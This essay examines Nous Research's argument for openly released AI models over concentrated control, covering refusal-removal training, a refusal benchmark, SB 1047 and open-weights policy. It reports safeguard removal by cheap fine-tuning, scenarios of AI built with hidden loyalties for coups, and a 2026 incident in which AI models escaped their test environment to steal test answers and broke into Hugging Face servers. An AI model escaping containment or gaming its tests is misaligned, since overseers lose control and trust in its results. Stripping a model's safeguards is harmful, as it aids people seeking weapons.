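# Nous Research's case against concentrated control of AI

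## What is Nous Research, and what does it say about who should control AI?

Nous Research is an American company that publishes AI language models for anyone to download and writes software for training such models over the internet. Its founders are Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and a developer who goes by Teknium. They believe that control of powerful AI by a few companies or governments is a grave danger in itself, separate from the risk of an AI acting against everyone's wishes, and that the remedy is to spread the technology widely. The company has argued for this view to lawmakers, from the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 to the open-weights letter of July 2026. It has also built Psyche, a network that lets the owners of computers in different places train a model together.

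Much of the dispute depends on what "open" means. A language model is a large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private and sells access to the model as a service, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. With an open-weights model, anyone can download the file, run it and change the model's behaviour by training it further. A developer can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied.

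"Open-source AI" requires more than open weights. It also covers the code and information about the data and training, though people disagree about how much information is enough. The Open Source Initiative, which has set standards for open-source software since the late 1990s, was still drafting its definition for AI when Nous Research published its 2024 essay *Open Source AI Ethics*. Nous often uses "open source" for open weights too.

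### From a chat server to a company

Malhotra told Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, that Nous began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord (a chat platform), GitHub and Twitter. ChatGPT had just come out, and Quesnelle recalls that the gap between it and anything open looked almost insurmountable. The volunteers, some of whom worked at AI labs by day, wanted to see how much of ChatGPT they could replicate. One early success was YaRN, a method for increasing the amount of text a model can process at once.

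Nous makes its best-known product, the Hermes series, by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that another developer has already trained and training it a little more on examples Nous chooses. This takes little computing power. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) report in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that the main training of their largest model took 2,086 GPU hours, or about sixteen hours on 128 chips. Its successor of August 2025 took far more, 71,616 GPU hours, but it too started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the smallest model in that family started from Alibaba's Qwen3. Quesnelle says that the data and methods behind Hermes are open along with the weights. That is true of the training Nous added, but Nous cannot publish the data used to train the original models because it never had it.

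Accounts differ on dates and job titles. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) dates the company's formation to 2023, but Quesnelle's recollection in May 2026, "maybe about two years ago", would make it a little later. Quesnelle appeared as chief executive in an October 2025 interview and as chief technology officer by May 2026. Dillon Rolnick was chief executive by October 2026. The company had twenty-odd staff in April 2025 and about thirty that October.

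### What the founders have said about power

Nous's fullest early statement is the 2024 essay, which mainly argues that closed, centralised AI concentrates power in a few hands and so invites abuse. The essay's central question is "Should we worry more about the AI than about the people controlling it?" Nous makes a mostly political argument, asking left-leaning readers how they would feel about Donald Trump controlling the licensing of machine intelligence, and right-leaning readers how they would feel about Kamala Harris determining what counts as misinformation. Governments change every few years, so whoever sets up central control over AI will pass it to successors they did not pick.

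Nous leaves that as a question, but its preferred answer is fairly clear. It calls catastrophic risks from AI "hypothetical" and accuses part of the industry of deliberately confusing them with the issue of whether a chatbot may say controversial things. But Nous doesn't argue in the essay that a rogue AI, one that acts against the wishes of everyone including its owners, is unlikely or would be less bad than a tyrant with an obedient AI. Nous accepts that closed companies have a right to exist but wants a counterweight to them.

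The mission statements on the company's website are shorter and have softened a little. In an earlier one, on its *Language Models* page, Nous Research committed to advancing human rights and freedoms through open-source models and to "supporting their unrestricted availability and use". By November 2026, its home page promised "open access to intelligence", without the word "unrestricted". The home page also repeated the 2024 essay's phrase that powerful AI belongs "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few".

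In his April 2025 remarks to Fortune, Malhotra talked more about how to train AI democratically than about dangers. He told Schwartz that open source and the "crypto ethos" share an emphasis on transparency and the individual, and that blockchain payments were the only way to make such a large, democratic training run possible. He did not compare concentrated power with rogue AI in those remarks.

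Quesnelle came closer to a comparison in October 2025, on a TWiT podcast (*Intelligent Machines 841 transcript*, 2025, machine-made). He argued that power can accumulate where one group knows much more than everyone else. His example was the centuries before the printing press, when a small class had the books and used that advantage to keep its power over the populace. Jeff Jarvis, one of the hosts, then suggested that guardrails give people a false sense of security. Quesnelle conceded that whether anyone will be able to control AI at all is a real question "on a long horizon". For now, he saw a choice between safety research done in private, which the public must take on trust, and research done in the open.

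*Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, TWiT's web summary of the same episode, gives a stronger version of Quesnelle's view, in which he suggests that the biggest threat is a tiny elite's control over what billions see and hear, rather than rogue superintelligence. TWiT labels the summary as AI-generated, so its wording is poor evidence of what he thinks. His answer to Jarvis is better evidence, and in it he puts the two worries on different timescales without saying which is worse.

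In May 2026, on the podcast Practical AI, Quesnelle described the company's constant aim as keeping a transformational technology from getting "locked behind a few closed companies". He said Nous had looked into training over the internet partly because of political talk of outlawing open models. He also said Nous had worked on recursive self-improvement, in which a model runs experiments on itself and automates its own development. Many people who fear rogue AI regard this as the most dangerous step, but Quesnelle presented it as a way for a small lab to get around the price of top researchers, whom he compared to NFL quarterbacks. When the hosts asked what he went to bed thinking about, he named the place of people in work and the chance that a generation brought up on AI might never learn to think critically.

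In October 2026, a post listed on Nous Research's *Nous Blog* announced new funding to create "AI that serves the people", which is consistent with the company's other statements. In these statements, Nous ranks concentrated power above the control problem, but mostly by emphasis. Nobody at Nous gives a probability for either danger in them, and Quesnelle, the founder who has talked about this most, accepts that the control problem may turn out to be real.

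### Neutral alignment

At most AI companies, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developer thinks it should, which includes refusing some requests. Nous wants the user to decide how the model behaves. "Neutrally aligned really just means aligned to you," Quesnelle told TWiT. Users do this mainly through the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells a model what role to play and how to read everything that follows. Nous trains Hermes on many system prompts, with a lot of role-play, so that the model can take up a left-wing, right-wing or any other point of view on request.

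For Hermes 3, Teknium and colleagues also filtered refusals out of the training data. The model follows its system prompt so closely that the largest version does not necessarily behave like a helpful assistant when the prompt is empty. In defense of this approach, they wrote that for Hermes, "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." They argued that a language model has very little power to act by itself, so safeguards belong in the applications that people build around it, and that putting them inside the model cuts off lines of thought in advance.

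In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect. They listed 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse, wrote 166 prompts to cover them, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was a refusal. They gave credit for complying, except in three categories where they gave credit for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. They averaged the results of five runs.

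| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

The most direct comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, since Hermes 4 started from the same base. Without the step-by-step reasoning that Llama lacks, Hermes 4 scored about twice as high, and most of that difference must come from Nous's further training. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-20b, yet it scored lowest in the table, while Grok 4, a closed model, came second. Open weights therefore don't make a model permissive, at least when it is released, but they do let other people make it more permissive afterwards. Nous has since published a technique for finding the neurons behind a behaviour and switching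 them off, with refusal as its worked example, and only someone who has the weights can use it.

The score is a limited measure of neutrality because it measures only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or did any harm. The single total also doesn't show how Hermes 4 did on the three reversed categories. Few people would object to those categories, but choosing them was a value judgement, and it means that Nous, too, thinks a model should refuse some requests whatever its user wants. In 2026 the company went further and chose a model's values itself, training a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values" and measuring the change with 803 prompts in seven categories. One can defend this as pluralism, since users can choose between this version and Alibaba's original, but offering models with different values is a different ideal from making a single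 model neutral.

The obvious objection is that a model aligned to its user is also aligned to malicious users. Leo Laporte, the host on TWiT, told Quesnelle that Nous sounded like the place to go for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. Quesnelle answered that Google was the place for that. He argued that the knowledge is already available, that Nous adds nothing to it, and that more people no doubt learned to make such things because of the printing press, which still wasn't a net loss to humanity. He called this a free speech argument.

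This seems right for Molotov cocktails. The argument gets weaker as a model's help goes beyond what a search would turn up, and Quesnelle himself has described how far beyond it can go. On Practical AI he called AI "a human capability multiplier" and cited Teknium as proof. Teknium, he said, could not have written an application from scratch, but had used AI tools to build the top open-source repository on GitHub. AI would presumably also help an amateur who meant harm. The Hermes 3 Technical Report proposes safeguards at the level of the application, which help where a business runs the application and wants them. But someone who downloads the weights to do harm also runs the application, and will leave the safeguards out. That leaves Nous's printing-press comparison, which is a bet that wide access does more good than harm. Whether the bet is a good one depends on how dangerous the models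 are, and the definition of neutral alignment cannot settle that.

### The money behind openness

Nous's business depends on the position it defends. According to Schwartz, it had raised about $20 million in seed rounds before April 2025, when it raised another $50 million at a "token valuation" of $1 billion. Nearly all of the $50 million came from Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. A token valuation prices the crypto tokens a company might issue rather than its shares. Nous had not yet decided whether to use its own token to pay contributors of computing power.

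In July, The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that Nous was finalising its next round, a raise of at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. Rolnick's October note on the company's website gave the final amount as $90 million. Nous did not give a valuation, but Dina reports that The Wall Street Journal again put it at $1.5 billion. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund M12, which are unexpected backers for a company that campaigns against concentrated control of AI. Nous will spend the money on a business version of its software agent, with a choice of models and private use as selling points.

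So Nous gains if good open models keep appearing and loses if a law stops developers from releasing them, because it builds Hermes from them and they are part of what it sells. Quesnelle used similar reasoning on Practical AI to explain why Nvidia had committed some $20 billion to open models. He said that they all end up running on Nvidia's chips, and that outcomes follow incentives.

The founders held their view as unpaid volunteers, which is some evidence that they mean it, though not that they are right. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to doubt some of Nous's claims more than others. Nous estimates that its agent accounts for about 2.5% of all the text that AI models process worldwide, but this is based on internal figures that outsiders can't check. Its argument that central control over AI will pass to leaders its designers did not choose doesn't depend on trusting Nous, and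 would be just as strong if OpenAI made it. Nous is less careful about this distinction in the 2024 essay, which says that many who want open models restricted "benefit personally when the freedom of others is constrained". Some of them surely do, but if that were enough to dismiss their case, it would be enough to dismiss Nous's too.

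## Is AI safer when it is open and widely held?

*Open Source AI Ethics*, which Nous published during the 2024 US election campaign, is its fullest argument that openness makes AI safer as well as fairer. Nous gives five reasons: people with concentrated power over AI may abuse it, secrets leak anyway, flaws are found faster when more people can look for them, safety researchers need access to weights, and dangerous knowledge is already public. These reasons are largely independent, so if one is wrong, the others can still hold.

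### Abuse of concentrated power

The essay's political worry is that control over AI will pass to leaders its designers did not pick. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share this worry, and in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) they describe what could go wrong in far more detail. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same check on a sitting government, which cannot antagonise its police and army too much because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove the check.

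Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to later generations, including systems the army buys. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sketches how that might begin, with an executive and some trusted researchers having unrestricted use of their company's next model. All of these scenarios require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its report.

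In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reached it by giving two uncertain steps about 40% each, although these multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether he should go higher, since either a company or a president might attempt a coup. He gave roughly the same figure for a takeover by AI itself, so one can take Nous's worry very seriously without ranking it above the control problem.

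Forethought and Nous disagree about the remedies. Davidson and his co-authors agree that making every capability public would do the most to stop one group from having exclusive access, but they reject it because some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them. They would share strategic ability widely, give hacking ability first to the people who secure critical systems, and keep military capabilities from wide release, with several government bodies overseeing them. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, military AI from more than one supplier, and no merging of the leading AI projects unless other risks require it. Davidson told AXRP that even two separate labs would bring many of the benefits. Each could audit the other's models, and one lab's AI could be able to shut down a robot that the other's AI was running.

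Nous writes as if the only alternative to open release were to hand AI to "a select and powerful few". That is a good argument against a monopoly, but there are many options between a monopoly and giving AI to everyone. Nous could reply that companies, regulators and auditors all belong to the circle it distrusts, since large firms already work closely with governments. Forethought partly agrees, conceding that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. Open release can't be undone in this way, because nobody can remove a model from thousands of private hard drives.

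It is less clear how much those copies would help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that whoever is ahead in technology could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. A released model is a weak check on someone who has a much better unreleased one. To help, open models would have to stay close to the frontier, and their owners would need enough computing power to run them.

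### Secrets leak

Nous Research also argues that closed models give no real protection, because "there is no such thing as closed source, only degrees of openness". It says that employees change jobs, hackers break in, and most people can be bribed. Of the three incidents Nous lists, only one was a leak of a model, a closed one from Mistral. The other two were a hack of OpenAI's internal messages and a data leak at Anthropic that affected customers.

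The essay's breach figures are shakier. Nous wrote that US federal agencies reported 32,000 "cybersecurity breaches" in 2023, up 10% in a year. The number matches the one in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) from OMB, the White House budget office, but OMB was counting "incidents". It put about 99% of the 32,211 incidents in a category for events that are unsubstantiated or inconsequential. The largest group was 12,261 cases of authorised users breaking their own agency's rules on acceptable use. Only eleven incidents were major, including a ransomware attack on a contractor that exposed the personal details of more than 2.8 million people.

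Nous also wrote that over 90% of Fortune 100 companies had suffered breaches of sensitive data, and that 60% had suffered a significant one in the past two years. Its source is unclear. *Fortune 100*, a web page by the security vendor Black Kite, also gives 60%, but for companies that had a breach at any time in the past. *21% of S&P 500 Companies Reported Breaches in 2023* (2024), by another vendor, SecurityScorecard, covers a single year and a larger set of companies.

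Correcting the numbers doesn't weaken the argument much, since one theft is enough to lose a model. Capabilities can also leak without a break-in, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based firms distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Nous's claim that closed models leak looks better supported now than it did in 2024.

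But a company still has reason not to publish a model that might be stolen. Nous says it is naive to trust in locks when there are doors everywhere, yet people who know a burglar could get past their lock still use it, because most passers-by aren't burglars. Publishing a model gives it to everyone on the same day, including people who could never have stolen it. Withholding it can also delay its spread, which helps if defenders use the time to prepare.

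The best reply for Nous is that if the people most likely to steal a closed model are also the most dangerous users, secrecy may leave the model with its owner and the thieves but keep it from everyone who might defend against them. This argument is strong when applied to hostile states, which can probably steal what they want, but weak when applied to a lone amateur or a small cult, whom secrecy may well be enough to stop.

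### Many eyes

Nous writes that the community behind Linux, the open-source operating system, outperforms private companies in both finding and fixing vulnerabilities, "averaging more than 50% faster". This claim probably comes from Schoen (2022), who analysed the security flaws that Project Zero, a Google team, reported to software makers between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix a flaw, compared with 44 for Google, 69 for Apple, 83 for Microsoft and 61 across all the software makers.

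Linux was 59% faster than the average at fixing flaws, but Project Zero had found all of these flaws itself, so the data can't show who is better at finding them. There were also only 25 Linux bugs, and Schoen warned that with such small samples the differences might not be statistically significant.

Schoen's figures for three web browsers show that open code doesn't guarantee quick repairs. The relevant code is open in all three, yet Chrome's developers took 30 days to get a fix to users, Firefox's took 38, and those of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, took 73. WebKit's developers published their fixes after about 12 days but took another 61 to ship them. Schoen pointed out that attackers could find the public fix and exploit the flaw in the meantime.

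It is harder to argue that openness improves safety for model weights than for a browser. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, but people mostly find a model's faults by trying it out. Open models are also harder to fix after release. Linux users install a security fix because the flaw puts them at risk. If a developer learns that its open model will help someone build a weapon, it can publish a safer version, but the people who wanted that help will keep the old one. A company that runs a closed model as a service can change it for every user at once.

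That seems to me the most serious problem with the comparison to Linux, and it has an awkward twist.

Once open weights are released, no official can order them back. This makes them useful against an abusive government, but Nous can't get that benefit without accepting that a bad release is also permanent and therefore does more harm.

### Research on the weights

Nous argues that without access to weights, progress on safety is at the discretion of two or three corporations. Some experiments do need that access. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts how the biologist Kevin Esvelt wanted to know how well a model's safeguards would survive once its weights were public. The test, which cost only a few hundred dollars, was to fine-tune an existing open model so that it became far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Esvelt concluded that releasing the weights of more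 capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however robust the safeguards.

Esvelt could run this experiment because the weights were open, which is Nous's point. But the result is a warning against releasing the next models' weights, because anyone with the weights and a few hundred dollars could try the same thing.

Researchers can also study a model that its owner hasn't published. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. OpenAI then brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). Forethought wants independent auditors to have this kind of deep access routinely. Nous's complaint still applies when the company chooses the auditors and sets the terms, as OpenAI could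 here, or when the auditors arrive only after something has gone wrong. A legal right of access for qualified researchers would address much of that complaint without putting the weights online, though it would do less for talented students who have no formal qualifications.

### Dangerous knowledge is already public

Quesnelle's answer about Molotov cocktails was that the knowledge is already out there. Nous had gone further in the 2024 essay, applying the same reasoning to biological weapons and terrorism. It said language models would no more create bioterrorists than celebrity cookbooks have created Michelin-star chefs.

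The cookbook comparison correctly implies that information is rarely what an attacker lacks most. Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse and had made large amounts of nerve agent, yet their attacks killed dozens of people, not millions. Nielsen fears that AI will increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". Unlike a cookbook, a chatbot can explain why an attempt failed and keep answering questions until the user succeeds.

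Nielsen accepts that "you can just Google this" was a reasonable reply to worries about early AI systems. He thinks the reply gets weaker as models improve, because combining published findings is much of what an outstanding scientist does. AlphaFold, an AI system for studying proteins, learned from public data and still surpassed the best human experts.

Developers have also become less sure of the 2024 claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that several of them released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This doesn't prove that the models would help, and the report also says it is hard to assess how far material obstacles still hold attackers back. But extra safeguards are much less reliable for open models, since users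 can remove them more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring. Nielsen notes that DeepSeek, whose weights are open, appeared to have few or no safeguards against biological misuse.

The evidence on hacking is more direct. After the July break-in, Hugging Face concluded in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI attack tools lower the cost of a broad, patient campaign and work at machine speed. An attacker could run such tools on a cheap open model or on a closed one with its safeguards bypassed. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it didn't yet know which kind its attacker had used.

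Nous's claim was about knowledge, but a tool that makes attacks cheaper and faster supplies labour. Nous could reply that attackers who use such tools may learn little that is new, but the added labour can still let them do a lot more harm with what they already know.

More capable models find things that no book contains. The ones that broke into Hugging Face discovered and used flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Those models were closed, and for the test OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse. Open models may not be far behind. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open weights is closing the gap with the United States. Nous's claim was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it was a claim about particular models, so it needs to be tested again with each new release.

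### An AI that nobody controls

Nous says little in the essay about an AI that escapes human control. "Remember, Skynet was closed-source," Nous writes, referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the view of people who expect something like Skynet: superintelligent AI is possible and may well come soon, and a machine pursuing some objective would have a reason to resist being turned off. If they are right, openly licensing such systems and spreading them among many owners wouldn't make any one of them safer, and would give more people the chance to be careless.

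Nous's preferred alternative to trusting people won't reassure them either. Nous would rely on "advanced cybersecurity systems that can dynamically modify and reinforce themselves", and software that rewrites itself is close to what they fear.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the nearest thing to a real case. OpenAI, a closed company, was running its models in an isolated environment, but they got out, apparently to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing. Keeping the weights private didn't keep the models under control, but it did let OpenAI shut one down afterwards, which no developer can do with an open model. OpenAI deactivated the most capable model involved, an unreleased prototype, then encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

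Hugging Face needed an open model to work out what had happened. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. These blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face says the team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords had to leave the company's systems.

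Simon Willison, who blogs about software, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said more broadly that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company makes its money from open models, but it was more careful in its own disclosure. There it advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves, and added that this is no argument against safeguards on closed models.

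OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. Forethought recommends much the same approach, though the access would have helped Hugging Face more before the attack. Hospitals and small firms that nobody thought to include in such a programme can still use an open model, but so can their attackers.

Nous also argues that people learn to cope with a technology by having it. It says far more people would be fooled by doctored images if only Adobe and a few others had had Photoshop in 2012. That is plausible for fakes, because much of the defence against them is knowing not to believe what you see, but familiarity with AI won't protect anybody from a virus.

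Nielsen thinks both sides in this dispute put too much weight on who controls AI. He worries about the destructive power that advanced AI would give to whoever has it, whether a government, a cult or the AI itself. Even if one company built a perfectly obedient system, others would build their own, unless the first used its lead to dominate everyone else. Nous has a similar fear of domination, and Nielsen also wants to move power away from the AI companies. But he would do it by building up institutions and defences across society, and he admits he doesn't fully know how to make that work. Nous is instead spreading the models themselves, which are as useful for attack as for defence.

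## What has Nous asked lawmakers to do about open models?

Nous has mostly asked lawmakers to leave open models alone. In September 2024, two of its founders urged California's governor to veto a safety bill, SB 1047, and in July 2026 the company signed an industry letter against restrictions on open weights. Both the bill and the ban that Washington was considering in 2026 could have cut off the models that Nous builds on, though neither targeted companies of its size.

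### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

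Developers of covered models had to guard the weights against theft, write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing a model, they had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

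Nous's fine-tuning was far below these thresholds, but small companies worried about how the bill would affect the companies that supplied their models. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, described this concern in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that small companies have access to advanced models because bigger companies made them available, and that the original developers will stop releasing models if they are liable for what others do with them.

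Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, a July 2024 newsletter article, distinguished this fear of liability for modified versions from the more familiar one that small developers can't afford to comply with rules. It considered liability the more serious problem for open models.

The final bill extended a developer's duty of care to copies that other people had altered. Anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough to cross the second threshold became the developer of a new model and took on the duties. Below that threshold, the original developer was apparently meant to stay responsible, but the drafting is muddled. Read literally, the clause covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all of them.

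Before the last round of amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) objected that the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The comparison is a little unfair because the bill dealt only with catastrophes. The final text also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This exclusion is very close to Nous's argument that dangerous knowledge is already public. If Nous is right, developers had little to fear from this part of the bill beyond the cost of tests and audits. Otherwise, the bill would have discouraged the release of the models that could do the most damage.

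The bill might also have discouraged some harmless releases. Nobody knew what a court would accept as "reasonable care", and a company that earns nothing directly from giving a model away has little reason to risk a lawsuit.

### The veto letter

*Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* lists 228 signatories, starting with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor. They told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment and small businesses. Quesnelle was the seventeenth to sign, and Mitra, who gave her title as chief executive of Nous, was the fifty-seventh. The page's last update is dated September 16, 2023, which must be a mistake for 2024.

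In his own comment, Quesnelle wrote that Nous had begun moving its corporate offices out of California in response to SB 1047. He compared the bill to the US government's treatment of encryption as a "munition" in the 1990s, which people now laugh at, and said it is much easier for a company to move to another state than to another country. In hers, Mitra called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". She predicted more concentrated monopolies, no gain in safety, and an exodus of young entrepreneurs.

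The encryption comparison works better as a warning about enforcement than as a description of the bill. Officials struggled to contain encryption software once people had copies, and they would have the same trouble with model weights. But encryption mostly protects the people who use it, whereas SB 1047 was about models that could help someone kill many people. The bill also let developers publish a model if they had tested it and taken reasonable care.

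Wiener (2024) had already answered the threat to leave in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, where he told Lofgren that the bill's duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were based. If the bill covered Nous at all, moving its offices would therefore not have exempted it. He added that people had wrongly predicted the same exodus over the state's data privacy law.

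Wiener's main reply on open models concerned the supposed "kill switch". Critics said the bill would require developers to be able to shut down models that strangers had downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener replied that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and the final text supports him, since it limits a shutdown to training and to copies "controlled by a developer". He also said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. This reassured open developers less, because Esvelt's experiment suggested that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning, too little to count as significant under the bill, can strip out a model's safeguards.

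Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, in a message that mentions neither open source nor regulatory capture. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Nous got the veto it wanted, but partly for a reason it should dislike, because a law that met Newsom's objection would cover smaller models and be more likely to apply to Nous.

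### Licences and regulatory capture

In its 2024 essay, also titled *From Black Box to Glass House*, Nous objects to licensing more than to any other kind of regulation. It says regulators are starting to require licences to build AI, "often down to what kind of mathematics may be used", and asks what the world would be like if people needed a licence to do maths or use the internet. It adds that it may be too early for bureaucrats to regulate open-source AI if technologists are still arguing over what it is.

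SB 1047 didn't require a licence, and Wiener stressed this by contrasting his bill with the licensing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. An official who grants licences can refuse one to a company the government dislikes, and the company must then fight for permission to start. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the developer had judged badly. Nous's worry about handing licensing power to the next president is therefore a good argument against Altman's proposal but a much weaker one against Wiener's.

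The point about definitions is weaker still, because a law can require tests of dangerous models without defining which of them count as open source. An earlier draft of SB 1047 included a definition, which Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face thought too narrow, but the final bill had none.

The charge of regulatory capture is more interesting because we can compare it with who took which side. Most of the big technology companies named in news coverage opposed SB 1047, which counts against the claim that powerful monopolies were behind it. According to CalMatters (2024), the opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup investor Y Combinator. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, all critics of the bill, had registered lobbyists working on it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024)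 named the supporters as the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk, the newspaper's own editorial board and Anthropic. Employees of Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the same veto letter as Mitra.

Anthropic fits the charge best. Google's parent company and Amazon had invested in it, and *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, a news explainer from that August, says Wiener relied partly on its advice when he revised the bill. But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that the changes Anthropic wanted included scrapping a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would be an odd request from a company hoping to use regulators against its rivals. Even after the revisions, Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that parts of it were still concerning.

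The bill also had some protection against capture. It replaced the division with a nine-member board that had to approve changes to the thresholds. One seat was for someone from the open-source community, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

Even so, the bill could have led to capture. Nous defines capture in the essay as something that can happen "intentional or not", and big companies often oppose rules that would hurt their smaller rivals even more. If Meta had stopped releasing its Llama models for fear of being sued, companies selling closed models would have gained, including OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Nous would have lost the models it was then fine-tuning. Mitra's worry about what the bill might do was reasonable, but her claim about who was trying to do it doesn't match the record.

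### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

By July 2026 the threat to open models came from Washington and concerned China. On July 16 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release its weights on July 27. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models. Lawfare noted that one independent index ranked it third in the world and another second, although Moonshot said the model trailed the best closed models.

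Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again considering a ban on advanced Chinese models. The options officials had considered the year before included putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist and making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all of them, but some of those colleagues had since left. A ban could have hurt Nous directly, because it has built some of its models on Alibaba's Qwen.

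The capture argument fits these events better than it fitted SB 1047. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said publicly that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". But the source was anonymous, and Sacks has long campaigned on this issue. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told reporters he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

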